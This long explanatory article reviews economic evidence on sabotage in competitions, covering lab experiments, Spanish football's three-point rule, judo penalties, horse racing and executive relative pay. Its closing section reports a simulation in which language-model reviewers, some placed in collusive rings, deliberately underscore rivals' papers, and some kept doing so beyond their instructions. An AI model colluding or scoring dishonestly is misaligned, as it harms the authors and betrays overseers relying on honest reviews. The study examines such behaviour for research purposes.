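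It is harder to tell whether people wanted to be ahead or disliked being behind. Either motive would explain why second-placed participants attacked the leader and last-placed participants attacked the person in second place. The attacks after ties suggest that people wanted to be ahead, because tied participants were not behind their rivals. However, they might also have attacked for fear of being overtaken. Because future co-workers could always see participants' records, the design also leaves open whether people cared about their rank for its own sake or about how it looked to others.

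When ranks were shown plainly, participants who could improve their own score bought about twice as many points as those who could spoil someone else's. This makes sense if they wanted status, since each point of sabotage hurt only one of their two co-workers. The difference disappeared when the computer displayed medals and donkey hats. No participant had both options, so nobody had to choose between them.

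In the other experiments, the winner received both money and the satisfaction of winning. Carpenter and colleagues could separate the two only by comparing grades that affected pay with grades that did not. Dato and Nieken paid a cash prize in every tournament with sabotage. Their results show that people sabotage when they can gain from it, but not how much they would sabotage for the satisfaction alone.

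Lazear's remedy of narrowing pay gaps may therefore not be enough. Chowdhury and Gürtler note that sabotage can continue without any difference in pay if people know how they rank. An employer who pays everyone the same but publishes a league table removes only the financial motive for sabotage. The table may still be worth publishing where employees can't affect each other's results, but the experiment by Charness and colleagues suggests that it loses much of its benefit where they can. Average scores were 5.7 points higher with ranking than without it when nobody could tamper with the scores, but only 2.4 points higher, before sabotage, when participants could.

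## Spanish football's three-point rule and other evidence from sport

Most field evidence on sabotage comes from sport, because referees record many of the things athletes do to each other and professionals compete for their living rather than for the few euros at stake in a laboratory tournament. Secrecy makes sabotage at work hard to study. Del Corral, Prieto-Rodríguez and Simmons (2009), in *The Effect of Incentives on Sabotage*, also mention that a broken machine can reduce a worker's output just as a saboteur can, and that firms rarely change their incentives in a way that allows a clean comparison of behaviour before and after. Sports authorities, by contrast, change their rules on a known date and for everyone at once. Palacios-Huerta (2025), in *The beautiful dataset*, adds that athletes do not change their behaviour because a researcher is watching.

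Sabotage is hard to measure in sport because even a clean tackle fits the economic definition, since defenders are paid to stop the other side from scoring. Researchers therefore usually count only rule-breaking as sabotage, and measure it by the fouls that referees punish. This measure misses fouls that referees don't see, so it depends partly on how closely they watch. When North American ice hockey added a second referee to some games, the number of recorded fouls did not fall. Players may have ignored the extra referee, or they may have fouled less while the referees caught more.

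A punished foul may not be sabotage. A tired defender who arrives late for the ball can injure an opponent without meaning to. If higher rewards make everyone run harder, such accidents will also increase.

### What the extra point changed

Football leagues used to give two points for a win, one for a draw and none for a defeat. England raised the reward for a win to three points in 1981. FIFA did the same for the 1994 World Cup, and leagues elsewhere followed in 1995, including Spain's from the 1995/96 season. The aim was to encourage attacking play. The change widened the gap between a win and a defeat from two points to three, but it changed the value of a goal only in some situations. The table shows how many points a goal is worth if it is the last of the match.

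| Goal | Two points for a win | Three points for a win |
|---|---|---|
| Level team scores | gains 1 | gains 2 |
| Level team concedes | loses 1 | loses 1 |
| Team one goal ahead concedes | loses 1 | loses 2 |
| Team one goal behind scores | gains 1 | gains 1 |

Suppose a team is level near the end of a match, and an all-out attack has a 20 percent chance of winning it and a 30 percent chance of losing it. Attacking lowers the team's expected points by 0.1 under the old rule (0.2 × 1 − 0.3 × 1) but raises them by 0.1 under the new one (0.2 × 2 − 0.3 × 1). In this example, the new rule encourages the team to attack, as FIFA intended.

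But the three-point rule also doubles what a leading team loses by conceding an equaliser, from one point to two. A foul that reduces the chance of a late equaliser by 5 percentage points used to be worth 0.05 points and is now worth 0.1. For a team that is a goal behind, an equaliser is still worth one point. If players respond to these incentives, fouling should increase most among teams that are winning.

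Teams may also become more cautious early in a match. Del Corral and colleagues cite a model by Brocas and Carrillo in which weaker teams defend at the start to avoid falling behind, then attack late, when the opponent has little time to reply.

### The same teams in two competitions

*Sabotage in Tournaments: Making the Beautiful Game a Bit Less Beautiful* (Garicano and Palacios-Huerta, 2005) compares Spanish league matches from 1994/95, the last season with two points for a win, with matches from 1998/99, when teams had had a few years to adapt to the three-point rule.

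Football might have become rougher in those years for other reasons. But as Palacios-Huerta explains in *Tras la senda de Galileo*, the same clubs also played in another tournament where the rewards had not changed, so it served as the comparison. If fouls rose by three a match in the league and by one in the other tournament, for example, the estimated effect of the new rule would be two fouls a match. This method, called difference-in-differences, assumes that without the rule both competitions would have changed by the same amount. If teams carried rougher habits from the league into the other tournament, the estimate would be too low.

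Teams attacked more under the new rule, but they also committed substantially more fouls. strategy+business' *What the Beautiful Game Reveals about the Dismal Science* reports that yellow cards, the referee's formal warnings, increased as well. When teams were ahead, they used more defenders, scored fewer goals and allowed their opponents fewer attempts. These changes offset the extra attacking, so the number of goals did not change.

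Attendance fell, and Garicano and Palacios-Huerta found that teams that fouled more reduced the crowds at their rivals' home grounds. A club had little reason to worry about this loss, because the clubs it visited bore much of it.

The comparison tournament can't show whether the extra fouls were deliberate. It controls for stricter refereeing or a change in fashion, as long as these affected both competitions, but harder running in the league would also have produced more accidental fouls. The behaviour of leading teams is more informative, because they gave up some of their own attack to stop the other side's rather than simply playing harder in every respect. But much of this obstruction was legal, and it shows only that the rule made obstruction more valuable.

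Research from other countries also suggests that the rule did little for attacking football overall. Del Corral and colleagues summarise several studies:

- In Portugal, favourites scored more goals after the change, while underdogs defended more and scored fewer.
- In England, the variability of goals changed, but the average number per match did not.
- In Germany, winning teams became more defensive, and both sides had fewer shots on goal.

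### Red cards and the state of the match

Del Corral and colleagues studied red cards, which referees give for violent or seriously dangerous play or for a second yellow card. The player must leave and the team continues with ten, which reduces its chance of winning. The researchers argued that because a red card hurts a team much more than a yellow, an increase in red cards is better evidence than an increase in yellows that players had more to gain from breaking the rules.

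They compared the last season under the old rule with the first under the new one, 840 matches in all. They avoided the 1998/99 season because by then FIFA had made tackles from behind punishable by a red card. That change is a weaker objection to Garicano and Palacios-Huerta's study than it seems, since a new law of the game would normally apply in the comparison tournament too. But using consecutive seasons has the further advantage that most of the teams and players were the same.

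The official match reports gave the minute of every goal and every red card, so the researchers knew the score each time a player was sent off.

| Red cards per match | 1994/95 (two points) | 1995/96 (three points) |
|---|---|---|
| Team behind | 0.20 | 0.16 |
| Teams level | 0.12 | 0.16 |
| Team ahead | 0.07 | 0.13 |
| Total | 0.39 | 0.45 |

The rate for leading teams almost doubled. A minute-by-minute analysis that accounted for the teams, the referee, the crowd and the time on the clock showed a similar pattern. In the first season, a leading team was 0.05 percentage points less likely than a level one to have a player sent off in a given minute. In the second season, it was 0.04 points more likely. This is a large change, because the average chance of a sending-off across both seasons was only about 0.23 percent a minute.

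The paper's measures of statistical certainty are less convincing. The paper calculates them as if the two seasons were the only independent observations, and two are too few for the method to work well. As a check, the raw numbers imply about 27 red cards for leading teams in 380 matches before the change and about 60 in 460 matches afterwards, a difference that chance would rarely produce. The decline among trailing teams and the increase in the total could both easily be due to chance.

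This study better addresses the possibility that fouls are a by-product of effort. Across both seasons, trailing teams received the most red cards, which del Corral and colleagues attribute partly to the extra effort of trying to catch up. Red cards alone are therefore a poor measure of sabotage. But if the new rule had only made everyone try harder, red cards should have risen for trailing teams as well. They rose instead for teams to whom stopping the opponent had become twice as valuable. The researchers still describe the extra red cards as defensive effort that "spills over" into illegal play, and some of those fouls were probably mistimed attempts at a fair tackle.

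Red cards were also more frequent in the last ten minutes, especially under the new rule. A late dismissal does less harm, because the team plays with ten for only a few minutes. Players also tire and collect second yellow cards late in a match, but they did so under the old rule too.

Unlike Garicano and Palacios-Huerta, del Corral and colleagues had no comparison group, so they could not rule out that something else had changed in Spanish football that year. Varela-Quintana, del Corral and Prieto-Rodriguez later studied whether the rule makes home teams more defensive. They compared line-ups and cards in the Italian and French leagues with those in the German and Spanish leagues, which served as the control group.

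### A free penalty in judo

The football studies concern the reward for winning, whereas Balafoutas, Lindner and Sutter (2012), in *Sabotage in Tournaments: Evidence from a Natural Experiment*, used judo to study what happens when sabotage is penalised less. A judo fighter scores by throwing an opponent or holding them down, and a perfect throw wins the fight at once. Referees give a penalty, or *shido*, for minor offences such as bending back an opponent's fingers, kicking their hand away to break a grip, or defending excessively.

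Under judo's old rules, a fighter's first penalty gave the opponent the lowest of four scores. The second raised this to the next score, and a fighter who received a fourth lost the fight. At the start of 2009 the International Judo Federation abolished the lowest score, so the first penalty became a warning that gave the opponent no score. A study compared all 1,422 fights from the 2007 and 2009 world championships.

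| | 2007 | 2009 |
|---|---|---|
| Fighters with no penalty | 66.3% | 42.3% |
| Fighters with one penalty | 23.7% | 27.4% |
| Fighters with two or more | 10.0% | 30.3% |
| Average penalties per fighter | 0.46 | 0.99 |
| Average time to first penalty | 139 seconds | 107 seconds |
| Fights decided by penalties | 10.6% | 17.3% |

Penalties had been declining between 2003 and 2007, so the increase did not continue an existing trend. Many of the fighters who still had no penalty in 2009 had won or lost by a perfect throw before they had much chance to use the free penalty. Without those fights, the share of fighters with no penalty fell from 49.6 to 23.3 percent.

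The increase in second penalties is harder to explain. The share of fighters with two or more penalties tripled, although two penalties put a fighter at the same total disadvantage as before. Because the first penalty now had no effect, the second accounted for all of that disadvantage. A fighter who weighed up each act separately should have been no more willing to commit a second offence, and perhaps less willing.

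Balafoutas and colleagues suggest that fighters used the free penalty early and then needed another later in the fight. The timing only partly supports this. The first penalty came about 30 seconds earlier, which left roughly 20 percent more time for a second in a five-minute fight, but the share of penalized fighters who received another rose from 30 to 53 percent.

Referees may account for some of the rest. A referee who knows that a penalty has no consequence for the fighter may be quicker to give it, and the data include only the penalties referees gave. The reform also changed the rewards slightly, because a weak throw that used to earn the lowest score now earned nothing. The experiment is therefore strong evidence that making penalties less severe leads to more of them, but somewhat weaker evidence about how much the fighters changed their behaviour.

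Judo separates sabotage from effort better than football does, because successful attacks and illegal defence are recorded separately. A fighter who bends back an opponent's finger adds nothing to their own score. Excluding the abolished score, the number of scores from throws and holds fell from 1.31 to 1.21 a fight, so there was no general rise in successful attacking. But referees also penalise stepping out of the contest area and passivity, which may just mean that a fighter is exhausted.

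Judo is also an individual sport, so a fighter who commits a foul bears all the risk and gets all the benefit, as an employee competing for promotion usually does. In football, a player who commits a useful foul risks being sent off while the whole team benefits, so some players may leave the fouling to others.

The 115 spectators surveyed at a tournament in Amsterdam strongly rejected the idea of seeing as many penalties as possible, giving it an average of 1.47 on a scale from 1 to 5.

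Heavier penalties should reduce sabotage, and *Dissent, sabotage, and leader behaviour in contests* (2019) finds that sanctions deter misconduct in European football. However, players can switch to offences that are punished less severely. After tackles from behind became a red-card offence, yellow cards in England increased but red cards did not. Del Corral and colleagues suggest replacing dismissals with a penalty kick or a temporary spell off the field, since a match of eleven players against ten is often less enjoyable to watch.

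### Handicaps in horse racing

An organiser can also affect the value of sabotage without changing the prize or the penalties. In a handicap race, the better horses carry more weight so that the others have a chance. Brown and Chowdhury (2017) studied British racing in *The hidden perils of affirmative action* and found that handicaps increased interference between runners.

The condition for profitable sabotage explains why. If one horse is certain to win by ten lengths, a rival jockey gains nothing by getting in its way and slowing it by two. If the handicapper reduces its expected lead to one length, the same act may decide the race. Similarly, in football, Del Corral and colleagues found fewer red cards when one team was several goals ahead, and *Sabotage in dynamic tournaments with heterogeneous contestants* finds that yellow cards in European matches are most common when the teams are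 one goal apart.

Close races can also cause accidental interference, because evenly matched horses run nearer to each other and are more likely to collide. Larger fields can have the same effect by crowding the horses together. The strongest evidence of sabotage would be interference that improves the offender's chances and is more common in evenly matched races, even when comparing horses that are the same distance apart.

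Affirmative action, like a handicap, tries to give weaker contestants a better chance. Chowdhury and Gürtler suggest that organisers may hesitate to use it if it also increases sabotage. Racing gives some reason for this concern, but a handicap makes sabotage more tempting only where contestants can get in each other's way.

### Weaker teams and frustrated favourites

In German football, Deutscher and colleagues (2013) found that weaker teams foul more, as their model predicts. The 2019 study of European football also found that weaker teams sabotage more. In judo, fighters received more penalties against higher-ranked opponents. Their own ranking mattered less, with higher-ranked fighters receiving slightly fewer penalties.

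At least part of this has a simpler explanation. Weaker teams have the ball less often and weaker fighters spend more time under attack, so they have more occasions to defend illegally. They could commit more offences without being more willing to break the rules. Researchers would have to compare offences per attack faced to separate willingness from opportunity. The judo result also can't show that saboteurs target the ablest rival, because a fighter has only one opponent.

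Women and men received similar numbers of penalties in judo, but men sabotaged more than women in Dato and Nieken's first experiment. Women at the judo championships fought only other women, so the judo comparison is weak evidence about contests between women and men.

*Sabotage in dynamic tournaments with heterogeneous contestants* finds that favourites who are losing badly increase their unsporting behaviour more than losing underdogs do. Deutscher's model would not predict this, because a favourite still has the better players and should gain more from attacking.

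Some fouls may come from frustration. *Expectations as Reference Points* compares the score in each minute with the result bookmakers expected. Players received more cards when their team was doing worse than expected, even after the analysis controlled for the actual score, and their behaviour reduced the team's chances of a good result. People commit sabotage for gain, so a foul that harms the offender's own team does not fit the term well. Simple counts of fouls and cards include many such fouls.

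Frustration cannot easily explain the increase in red cards in Spain after 1995, though. The increase was largest among teams that were winning, which had the least reason to be frustrated.

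## Executives paid relative to rival firms

A company's board can choose whether to tie its chief executive's pay to performance relative to other firms, and more boards now do so. Bloomfield (2023), in *Performance Pay Plans, Power and Product Prices*, reports that about 11 percent of firms tied the chief executive's pay to a chosen group of peer firms in 2006, and about 29 percent did in 2019. Strategic Finance's *The effect of relative performance evaluations* reports a rise from about 20 to 65 percent, but probably also counts comparisons with a stock market index. Under such contracts, the average chief executive can earn roughly $7 million by outperforming the peer group.

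An executive paid relative to rival firms has the same motive for sabotage as an employee competing for promotion. In *Relative Performance Evaluation for Chief Executive Officers* (1990), Gibbons and Murphy thought sabotage unlikely at this level because chief executives have little contact with their counterparts. But executives control their firms' prices, output and advertising, so they can reduce rivals' profits without any contact, for example by undercutting their prices.

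### Filtering out shared luck

Boards have the same reason as other employers to compare people, which is to remove the luck they share. An oil company's profits, for example, rise with the price of oil, whoever runs it. In a simple relative pay plan, pay rises with:

*own profit − λ × rival's profit*

The weight λ (lambda) is zero under an absolute reward. If λ is 1, only the difference between the two firms matters.

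Boards can also give the rival's performance a weight λ between 0 and 1, which reduces noise even where a full comparison would not. If each firm's own luck has variance σ² and their shared luck has variance τ², the variance of the pay measure is σ² + λ²σ² + (1 − λ)²τ², which is smallest when λ = τ²/(σ² + τ²). If both variances are 1, the total is 2 with either no comparison or a full one, but 1.5 when λ is one half.

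This calculation assumes that the executive can't affect the rival's profit.

### What the weight does to prices

Suppose two firms sell the same product at a price of 130 minus their combined output, and each unit costs 10 to make. If they produce *q*₁ and *q*₂, the first firm's manager maximises:

*(120 − q₁ − q₂) × (q₁ − λq₂)*

The first bracket is the margin on each unit. Producing one more unit earns that margin but lowers the price by 1, which costs the firm *q*₁ on its other sales. It also costs the rival *q*₂, which the manager values at λ*q*₂. The manager therefore expands until the margin equals *q*₁ − λ*q*₂. When both managers have the same λ and produce the same output:

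*price − marginal cost = (1 − λ) × output of each firm*

With λ = 1 the right side is zero, so the price falls all the way to marginal cost.

| λ for both managers | Output of each firm | Price | Profit of each firm |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 30 | 70 | 1,800 |
| 0 | 40 | 50 | 1,600 |
| 0.5 | 48 | 34 | 1,152 |
| 1 | 60 | 10 | 0 |

When λ is −1, each manager's pay rises as much with the rival's profit as with their own firm's, so the two firms together act like a monopoly.

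If two firms each produce 40 units and one manager raises output to 45, that firm's profit falls by 25 and the rival's falls by 200. This is sabotage in the economic sense if the manager does it because of relative pay, although customers benefit from the lower price.

### An unprofitable act that pays the manager

The same pay scheme can also reward conduct that hurts customers. In one version of the coal example, a wage contract raised costs by $1.50 a ton for the dominant firm and $2 a ton for its small rivals, but raised the price of coal by only about $1.23 a ton. The dominant firm lost about $16, while the rivals lost 77 cents on each of their 40 tons, or about $31 in total.

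A manager who maximises the firm's profit would reject this contract. The contract changes the objective of a manager paid relative to the rivals by −16 + 31λ, which is positive once λ exceeds about 0.53. (If the rivals cut their output to 37 tons, they lose about $30 and the threshold is closer to 0.55.) The producers together lose $47, and buyers pay more for coal.

Relative pay therefore relaxes the usual condition for raising rivals' costs, so that a loss is worth taking whenever:

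*own loss < λ × rivals' loss*

### Why owners might want an aggressive manager

Shareholders lose money in both examples, but they may still gain from giving a manager such a contract if rivals know about it. Bloomfield credits several economists with versions of this idea, including Vickers (1985) and Fershtman and Judd (1987), who showed that paying managers partly for sales can commit a firm to aggressive competition.

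In the two-firm example, suppose only the first firm's owners adopt λ = 1. Their manager produces 60 units. The rival's manager, who is paid on absolute profit, does best by cutting output to 30. The price is 40, and the first firm earns 1,800 instead of 1,600 while the rival earns only 900. The contract works because the rival believes the first firm will keep its output high, so it would fail if the rival couldn't see it or expected the owners to change it.

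But the rival's owners can do the same. If each side sets its λ knowing how the managers will respond, both choose one third. Each firm then produces 45 units and earns 1,350, less than if neither had used relative pay. The owners face the same prisoner's dilemma as the two workers who sabotage each other.

The argument reverses when firms compete by setting prices, because a rival usually responds to a higher price by raising its own. Owners then gain from a manager who is reluctant to start a price war. Aggarwal and Samwick (1999), in *Executive Compensation, Strategic Competition, and Relative Performance Evaluation*, argued that owners who need to soften competition can do best by rewarding a manager for rivals' success as well as the firm's own. This would explain why boards used relative pay less than the argument about shared luck implies.

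*Designing Managerial Incentives in Competitive Markets* (Ivars, 2026) challenges the view that the type of competition determines the form of pay. In its model, relative pay is best when firms' results tend to rise and fall together, and competition only affects whether it is worth paying for effort at all. But the model assumes that one manager's actions can't change the other's chance of success, so it leaves out sabotage, the main drawback of relative pay in the examples above.

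Firms may also become aggressive without any owner planning it. In 1989 the economist Mark Schaffer argued that firms that maximise profit are not always the most likely to survive, because survival can depend on doing better than competitors. Giving up profit to hurt a rival more is often called spite, although it doesn't require a desire to do harm. In the two-firm example, a firm that gives up 25 to cost its only rival 200 gains 175 relative to that rival.

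This holds only when there are few firms. If a firm has one direct rival but competes for survival with ten firms in all, the same act lowers the ten firms' average profit by only 20, less than the 25 it costs. Likewise, an executive paid relative to an index of 500 companies gains almost nothing by harming one of them.

### What cartel members did

If boards avoid relative pay because they fear sabotage, we would expect them to use it more when managers can't compete aggressively. Bloomfield, Marvao and Spagnolo (2020), in *Relative Performance Evaluation, Sabotage and Collusion*, tested this prediction on illegal cartels, whose members agree on prices or output or divide up the market. The figures here come from the 2020 working paper; a journal published the study in 2023.

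In their model, the best λ can be much lower when the manager can sabotage the rival. If the manager's risk aversion, the variances and the damage each unit of aggression does to the rival are all set to 1, the best λ is 0.5 for a manager who can't affect the rival and about 0.1 for one who can. Joining a cartel should move a firm closer to the case where the manager can't affect the rival.

The researchers combined pay data for large listed companies with records of cartels convicted in the United States and the European Union. The sample covered 2,026 firms from 1998 to 2014, or 22,276 firm-years (a firm-year is one firm in one year). Of these firms, 106 belonged to a cartel at some point, for a total of 708 firm-years.

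In an average year, about 7 percent of firms used peer-based relative pay. Cartel membership raised that share by 4.7 to 6.8 percentage points, depending on the controls, which made members about 60 to 100 percent more likely to use it. Members also chose peers with more similar products, often including other members of the same cartel. Membership made no clear difference to the use of pay based on comparison with a broad index, where sabotage would be pointless.

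The increase was about 12 points in concentrated industries, where one firm can do more damage to another, and about 3 points elsewhere. This fits the theory, but both estimates are so imprecise that the gap between them could be due to chance.

The end of a cartel is a better test, because the authorities largely determine when it happens. Firms were about five times as likely as usual to drop peer-based relative pay in the year after their cartel ended. The rate had already begun to rise the year before, perhaps because firms saw the investigation coming, and it was back to normal two years after the end. The increase occurred only in concentrated industries, and the difference from other industries is harder to attribute to chance in this test.

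The comparison with the usual rate overstates the effect, though, because that rate includes firms that had no relative pay to drop. In an ordinary year, roughly one in five firms that used relative pay dropped it, and cartel members were about twice as likely as other firms to use it. Among the approximately 100 cases in which a firm's cartel ended, about three firms would therefore have dropped relative pay anyway. The reported rates imply that about eight did. The increase is still noticeable, but it is based on very few firms.

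### Relative pay and aggressive conduct

Bloomfield and coauthors then looked for signs of the aggression that boards supposedly feared. In years when a firm outside a cartel used peer-based relative pay, its sales and costs were each about 5 percent higher relative to its assets. Its costs per dollar of sales were about 1 percent higher, and its advertising spending was about 22 percent higher relative to assets. Firms in cartels showed no such pattern.

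The results for cartel members are weak evidence that collusion stopped the aggression. They come from at most 707 firm-years (176 for advertising), and the estimates are too imprecise to rule out increases as large as those outside cartels. Sales and advertising could also have risen because a firm was expanding for other reasons when it adopted relative pay.

The researchers considered several other explanations for the link with cartels:

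- **Relative pay causes collusion.** Managers might form a cartel to escape the fierce competition that relative pay creates. But cartel membership predicted relative pay in the following year and not in the previous one.
- **Cartels increase shared luck.** Boards would then have more reason to filter it out. However, firms' share prices moved with those of their peers about as much during the cartel as before and after it.
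- **A new chief executive gets a new contract.** The increase in dropped plans remained among firms that kept the same chief executive.
- **Convictions lead to a general overhaul of pay.** The number of awards and the share paid in restricted stock did not change noticeably.

Convicted cartels may differ from undetected ones, and relative pay may make a cartel easier to catch. Boards may not know about an illegal agreement, although the European Commission's reports mention that large shareholders knew in 35 percent of cases. A board that didn't know might still keep relative pay because the firm seemed to do well with it.

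A more serious difficulty is that relative pay should make managers want to cheat on a cartel. Suppose the two firms in the earlier example agree to produce 30 units each, earning 1,800 apiece. A manager paid on absolute profit could add 225 to profit by secretly producing 45 units, but would then lose 200 in every later period if the rival returned to ordinary competition.

With λ = 1, the manager gains nothing from keeping the agreement because the two firms' profits are equal. Cheating by producing 60 units raises the firm's profit to 900 more than its rival's. If the agreement then collapses, both profits fall to zero and the manager is no worse off than under the agreement. Firms in a cartel could safely use relative pay only if λ were small or something other than the manager's pay kept them to the agreement.

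Competition Policy International's *CEO Compensation and Product Market Collusion* predicts that shareholders who want to encourage collusion should instead let the chief executive's pay rise with the performance of peer firms. Paying in shares may also help, because the share price reflects the losses that would follow if the cartel broke down.

ECGI's *There is value in collaboration* reports that, between 1999 and 2023, each additional trade association membership was linked to a 17 percent decline in the use of relative pay. The decline occurred only in comparisons with fellow members.

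The two findings can both be right if cartels bind managers more tightly than trade associations do. A manager who must follow an agreed price has little room for sabotage, so the board can use relative pay to filter out luck. Trade association members make fewer firm commitments, so a board that wants its manager to cooperate with other members must not reward the manager for harming them. But nobody has tested this explanation directly, and it holds only if cartels can survive the temptation to harm rivals that relative pay creates.

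### Prices in shops

Sales and advertising are only indirect signs of aggression. Bloomfield (2023) used shop scanner data on the prices of about 294,000 products from 116 listed companies between 2007 and 2018. The products were in 1,052 narrow categories, such as toothpaste and paper towels. A company often dominates some categories and has a tiny share of others, but its chief executive has the same contract for all of them, so Bloomfield could compare products within the same company.

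Prices were lower when a chief executive's pay depended on beating peers' accounting results, such as sales or profits. The estimated reduction was about 11 percent for a firm with 50 percent of the market and 1.5 percent for a firm with 5 percent. Among firms with this type of pay, those with large market shares charged less in categories where more of their peers competed. This effect was absent in categories where no peers competed. The reductions were also larger where customers switched more readily between brands. Across-the-board price cuts would not easily explain these patterns.

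The toothpaste maker Colgate-Palmolive shows the same pattern. When it began paying executives relative to rival firms, its prices fell by almost 10 percent in a tooth-cleaning category where it had 36 percent of the market. Its prices barely moved in several soap and cleaning categories where it had about 10 percent.

Across the whole sample, large firms' prices fell within three months of the new contract. The pattern also appeared in categories that brought in little of a company's revenue, which makes it less likely that boards introduced the contracts as part of a wider campaign to win customers in their main markets. Only about 14 companies ever used this type of pay, but the results did not depend on any one of the 20 largest companies in the sample.

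### Share prices and the wider economy

Plans based on relative share prices are more common, and Bloomfield found no link between them and product prices. Cutting prices is a slow and expensive way to lower a rival's share price, and publishing bad news is cheaper. Bloomfield, Heinle and Timmermans found in *Relative Performance Evaluation and Strategic Peer‐Harming Disclosures* that firms with such plans routinely disclose information that lowers their peers' share prices, sometimes mentioning the peers by name. The disclosures tend to concern the peers whose losses would benefit the chief executive most.

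The affected share prices do not recover, which suggests that the information is accurate. Investors may therefore benefit from it, as voters may when a candidate exposes an opponent's lies.

Bongioanni, Pellegrino and Shen (2025), in *Crushing the Competition*, estimated the effect of relative pay on the American economy. They used more than 350,000 executive contracts from 2006 to 2021 to calculate how much weight each firm's managers put on every other firm's profits, and used these weights in a model of competition between listed companies. In the model, relative pay raised output by only about 0.09 percent and lowered markups by 0.06 percent. Consumers gained about 0.1 percent, and profits fell by a similar percentage.

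The effects are small because most contracts reward managers mainly for absolute results. About nine in ten performance goals were absolute, and in 2021 about 40 percent of the firms with relative pay used only broad indices. Even if these firms based all their performance pay on relative results, the total gain would only double to about 0.1 percent. The total can be small even if a few dominant companies make large price cuts, because few firms combine a large market share with a contract that targets close competitors.

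The estimates come from simulations that assume managers respond to their contracts as the theory predicts. In the model, managers can harm rivals only by producing more, which benefits consumers. The model leaves out conduct that would raise prices, such as the coal contract, and none of these empirical studies tested for it.

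## Language-model reviewers who can mark down their competitors

Reviewers at a scientific conference can hurt their rivals directly, because they score papers that compete with their own, whereas executives can usually hurt rival firms only through the market. Like the students who graded each other's envelopes, reviewers have a reason to undervalue good work.

At some conferences, the right to submit papers now also depends on reviewing. ICLR, one of the largest machine-learning conferences, will let researchers submit only one paper to its 2027 meeting on which none of the authors is a qualified reviewer, and people qualify by having papers accepted at major conferences. A low score can therefore limit how many papers a researcher can submit later, as well as getting the current one rejected. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *When Reviews Gate Access*, simulated such a conference, first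 with agents that calculate their best choice and then with language models.

### The simulated conference

In the basic version, 500 agents in five research areas write papers and review each other's work for 20 rounds. Each paper gets four reviewers from its own area, who see its quality imperfectly and score it on a six-level scale. The conference accepts the top 27 percent in each area. A reviewer can sabotage a paper by scoring it two levels too low. Each dishonest review has a 1 percent chance of being audited, and a reviewer who is caught can't submit papers for two rounds.

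The first set of agents contains no language model. Each agent maximizes its expected acceptances minus the expected loss from a ban. The amount of sabotage depends heavily on how the conference limits submissions.

| Limit on submissions per round | Share of chances to sabotage taken | Change in total quality of accepted papers |
|---|---|---|
| Always three papers | 10% | −1.5% |
| One to five papers, depending on past scores | 61% | −13.5% |

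When the submission limit is fixed, a low score helps the saboteur only if it pushes a rival's paper below the cutoff. When the limit depends on past scores, a low score can also reduce how many papers the rival may submit later, which probably explains why sabotage is much more common under that rule.

The table assumes that agents never make mistakes. Under the fixed limit, agents gain so little from sabotage that they are almost indifferent to it, so small random errors have a large effect. When Li and colleagues added such errors, the loss of quality rose from 1.5 to about 7 percent. The loss under the other rule hardly changed, so that result is more dependable.

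In another version, only agents with an accepted paper could review. Sabotage then favoured agents who could review from the start. They averaged 0.316 acceptances a round, compared with 0.287 for the others. When all reviewers were honest, the two groups did almost equally well.

### How a ring multiplies the gain

A reviewer who gets a competitor's paper rejected frees one place at the conference but can't choose who gets it. As in Konrad's argument about contests with many rivals, most of the benefit goes to others. A ring of reviewers who agree to help each other recovers some of that benefit.

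Suppose that |*Q*| rejected papers are equally likely to take the free place, and that *q* of them belong to the saboteur. Li and colleagues prove the following for one successful act of sabotage:

*gain to a lone reviewer = q/|Q|*

*gain to a member of a ring of k agents = kq/|Q|*

The second formula assumes that every member has *q* papers among those rejected and that the saboteur values a colleague's acceptance as much as their own. The ring then has *kq* papers that could take the place, instead of *q*. The risk of an audit is the same in both cases, because it depends only on the score the reviewer gives.

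In the model, an area of 100 agents submits about 108 papers a round, and the conference accepts 29 of them. An average agent therefore loses about 0.58 acceptances from a two-round ban, and a 1 percent risk of that ban lowers its expected acceptances by about 0.006.

A lone reviewer with one rejected paper gains 0.0125 (1/80) of an acceptance if the sabotage succeeds. The sabotage is worth attempting only if its chance of success is above about 46 percent. For a member of a ring of five with one rejected paper each, the gain is 0.0625, and a chance of about 9 percent is enough.

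The multiplication comes from the shared goal, not from membership itself. A member who cares only about their own papers gains *q*/|*Q*|, like any other reviewer, and would rather a colleague took the risk.

### What the language models did

Li and colleagues then gave the decisions to two language models, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and Qwen3.7-Flash. They ran 90 conferences, each with 50 agents in one area for ten rounds, and made 140,757 calls to the models. In some conferences, ten agents formed two rings of five. Ring members could sabotage outsiders and give each other's papers the top score, and their instructions were to maximise the ring's total acceptances.

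| Share of chances to sabotage taken | DeepSeek, fixed limit | DeepSeek, limit based on scores | Qwen, fixed limit | Qwen, limit based on scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agents outside rings | 12% | 20% | 13% | 11% |
| Agents inside rings | 75% | 80% | 30% | 32% |

The submission rule had far less effect on the language models than on the calculating agents. Tying the limit to past scores raised sabotage by the calculating agents from 10 to 61 percent. Among agents outside rings, sabotage rose by only 8 percentage points for DeepSeek and fell slightly for Qwen. An organiser who used the calculating agents to predict how the language models would behave would have overestimated the damage from this rule and underestimated how often ring members sabotage outsiders.

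Ring membership had a large and consistent effect on sabotage. In all ten DeepSeek conferences that allowed both rings and sabotage, every ring member sabotaged more often than every outsider who had at least five chances to do so.

Sabotage did not reduce the total quality of accepted papers in the DeepSeek conferences. Without rings, that total was about 8 percent higher than with honest reviewers under the fixed limit, and 15 percent higher under the other rule. This is probably because DeepSeek authors submitted more papers when sabotage was possible. The share of decisions to submit nothing fell from 13 to 7 percent under the fixed limit and from 28 to 16 percent under the other rule. Since the conference accepts a fixed share of submissions, more submissions mean more accepted papers and a larger total. The larger total is therefore weak evidence about whether sabotage made reviewers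 worse at picking the best papers.

### When members count only their own papers

The instructions told ring members to value their allies' acceptances, which gave them a good reason to sabotage outsiders. To test whether this was the only reason, Li and colleagues ran a version under the fixed limit that told members to count only their own papers, as everyone else did.

| Share of chances to sabotage taken | Inside rings | Outside rings | Gap | Gap with the shared goal |
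|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | 39% | 12% | 28 points | 63 points |
| Qwen | 26% | 15% | 12 points | 17 points |
| Calculating agents | 14% | 17% | −3 points | |

DeepSeek agents kept 44 percent of the original gap and Qwen agents kept 71 percent. The calculating agents behaved as the proposition implies, with members sabotaging no more than outsiders. The shared goal therefore explains only part of what the language models did.

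Qwen's percentage is higher only because its original gap was small. Its remaining gap was less than half as large as DeepSeek's, so the higher percentage doesn't mean that its agents were more loyal. The percentages also varied between the five repetitions, from 36 to 58 for DeepSeek and from 49 to 90 for Qwen.

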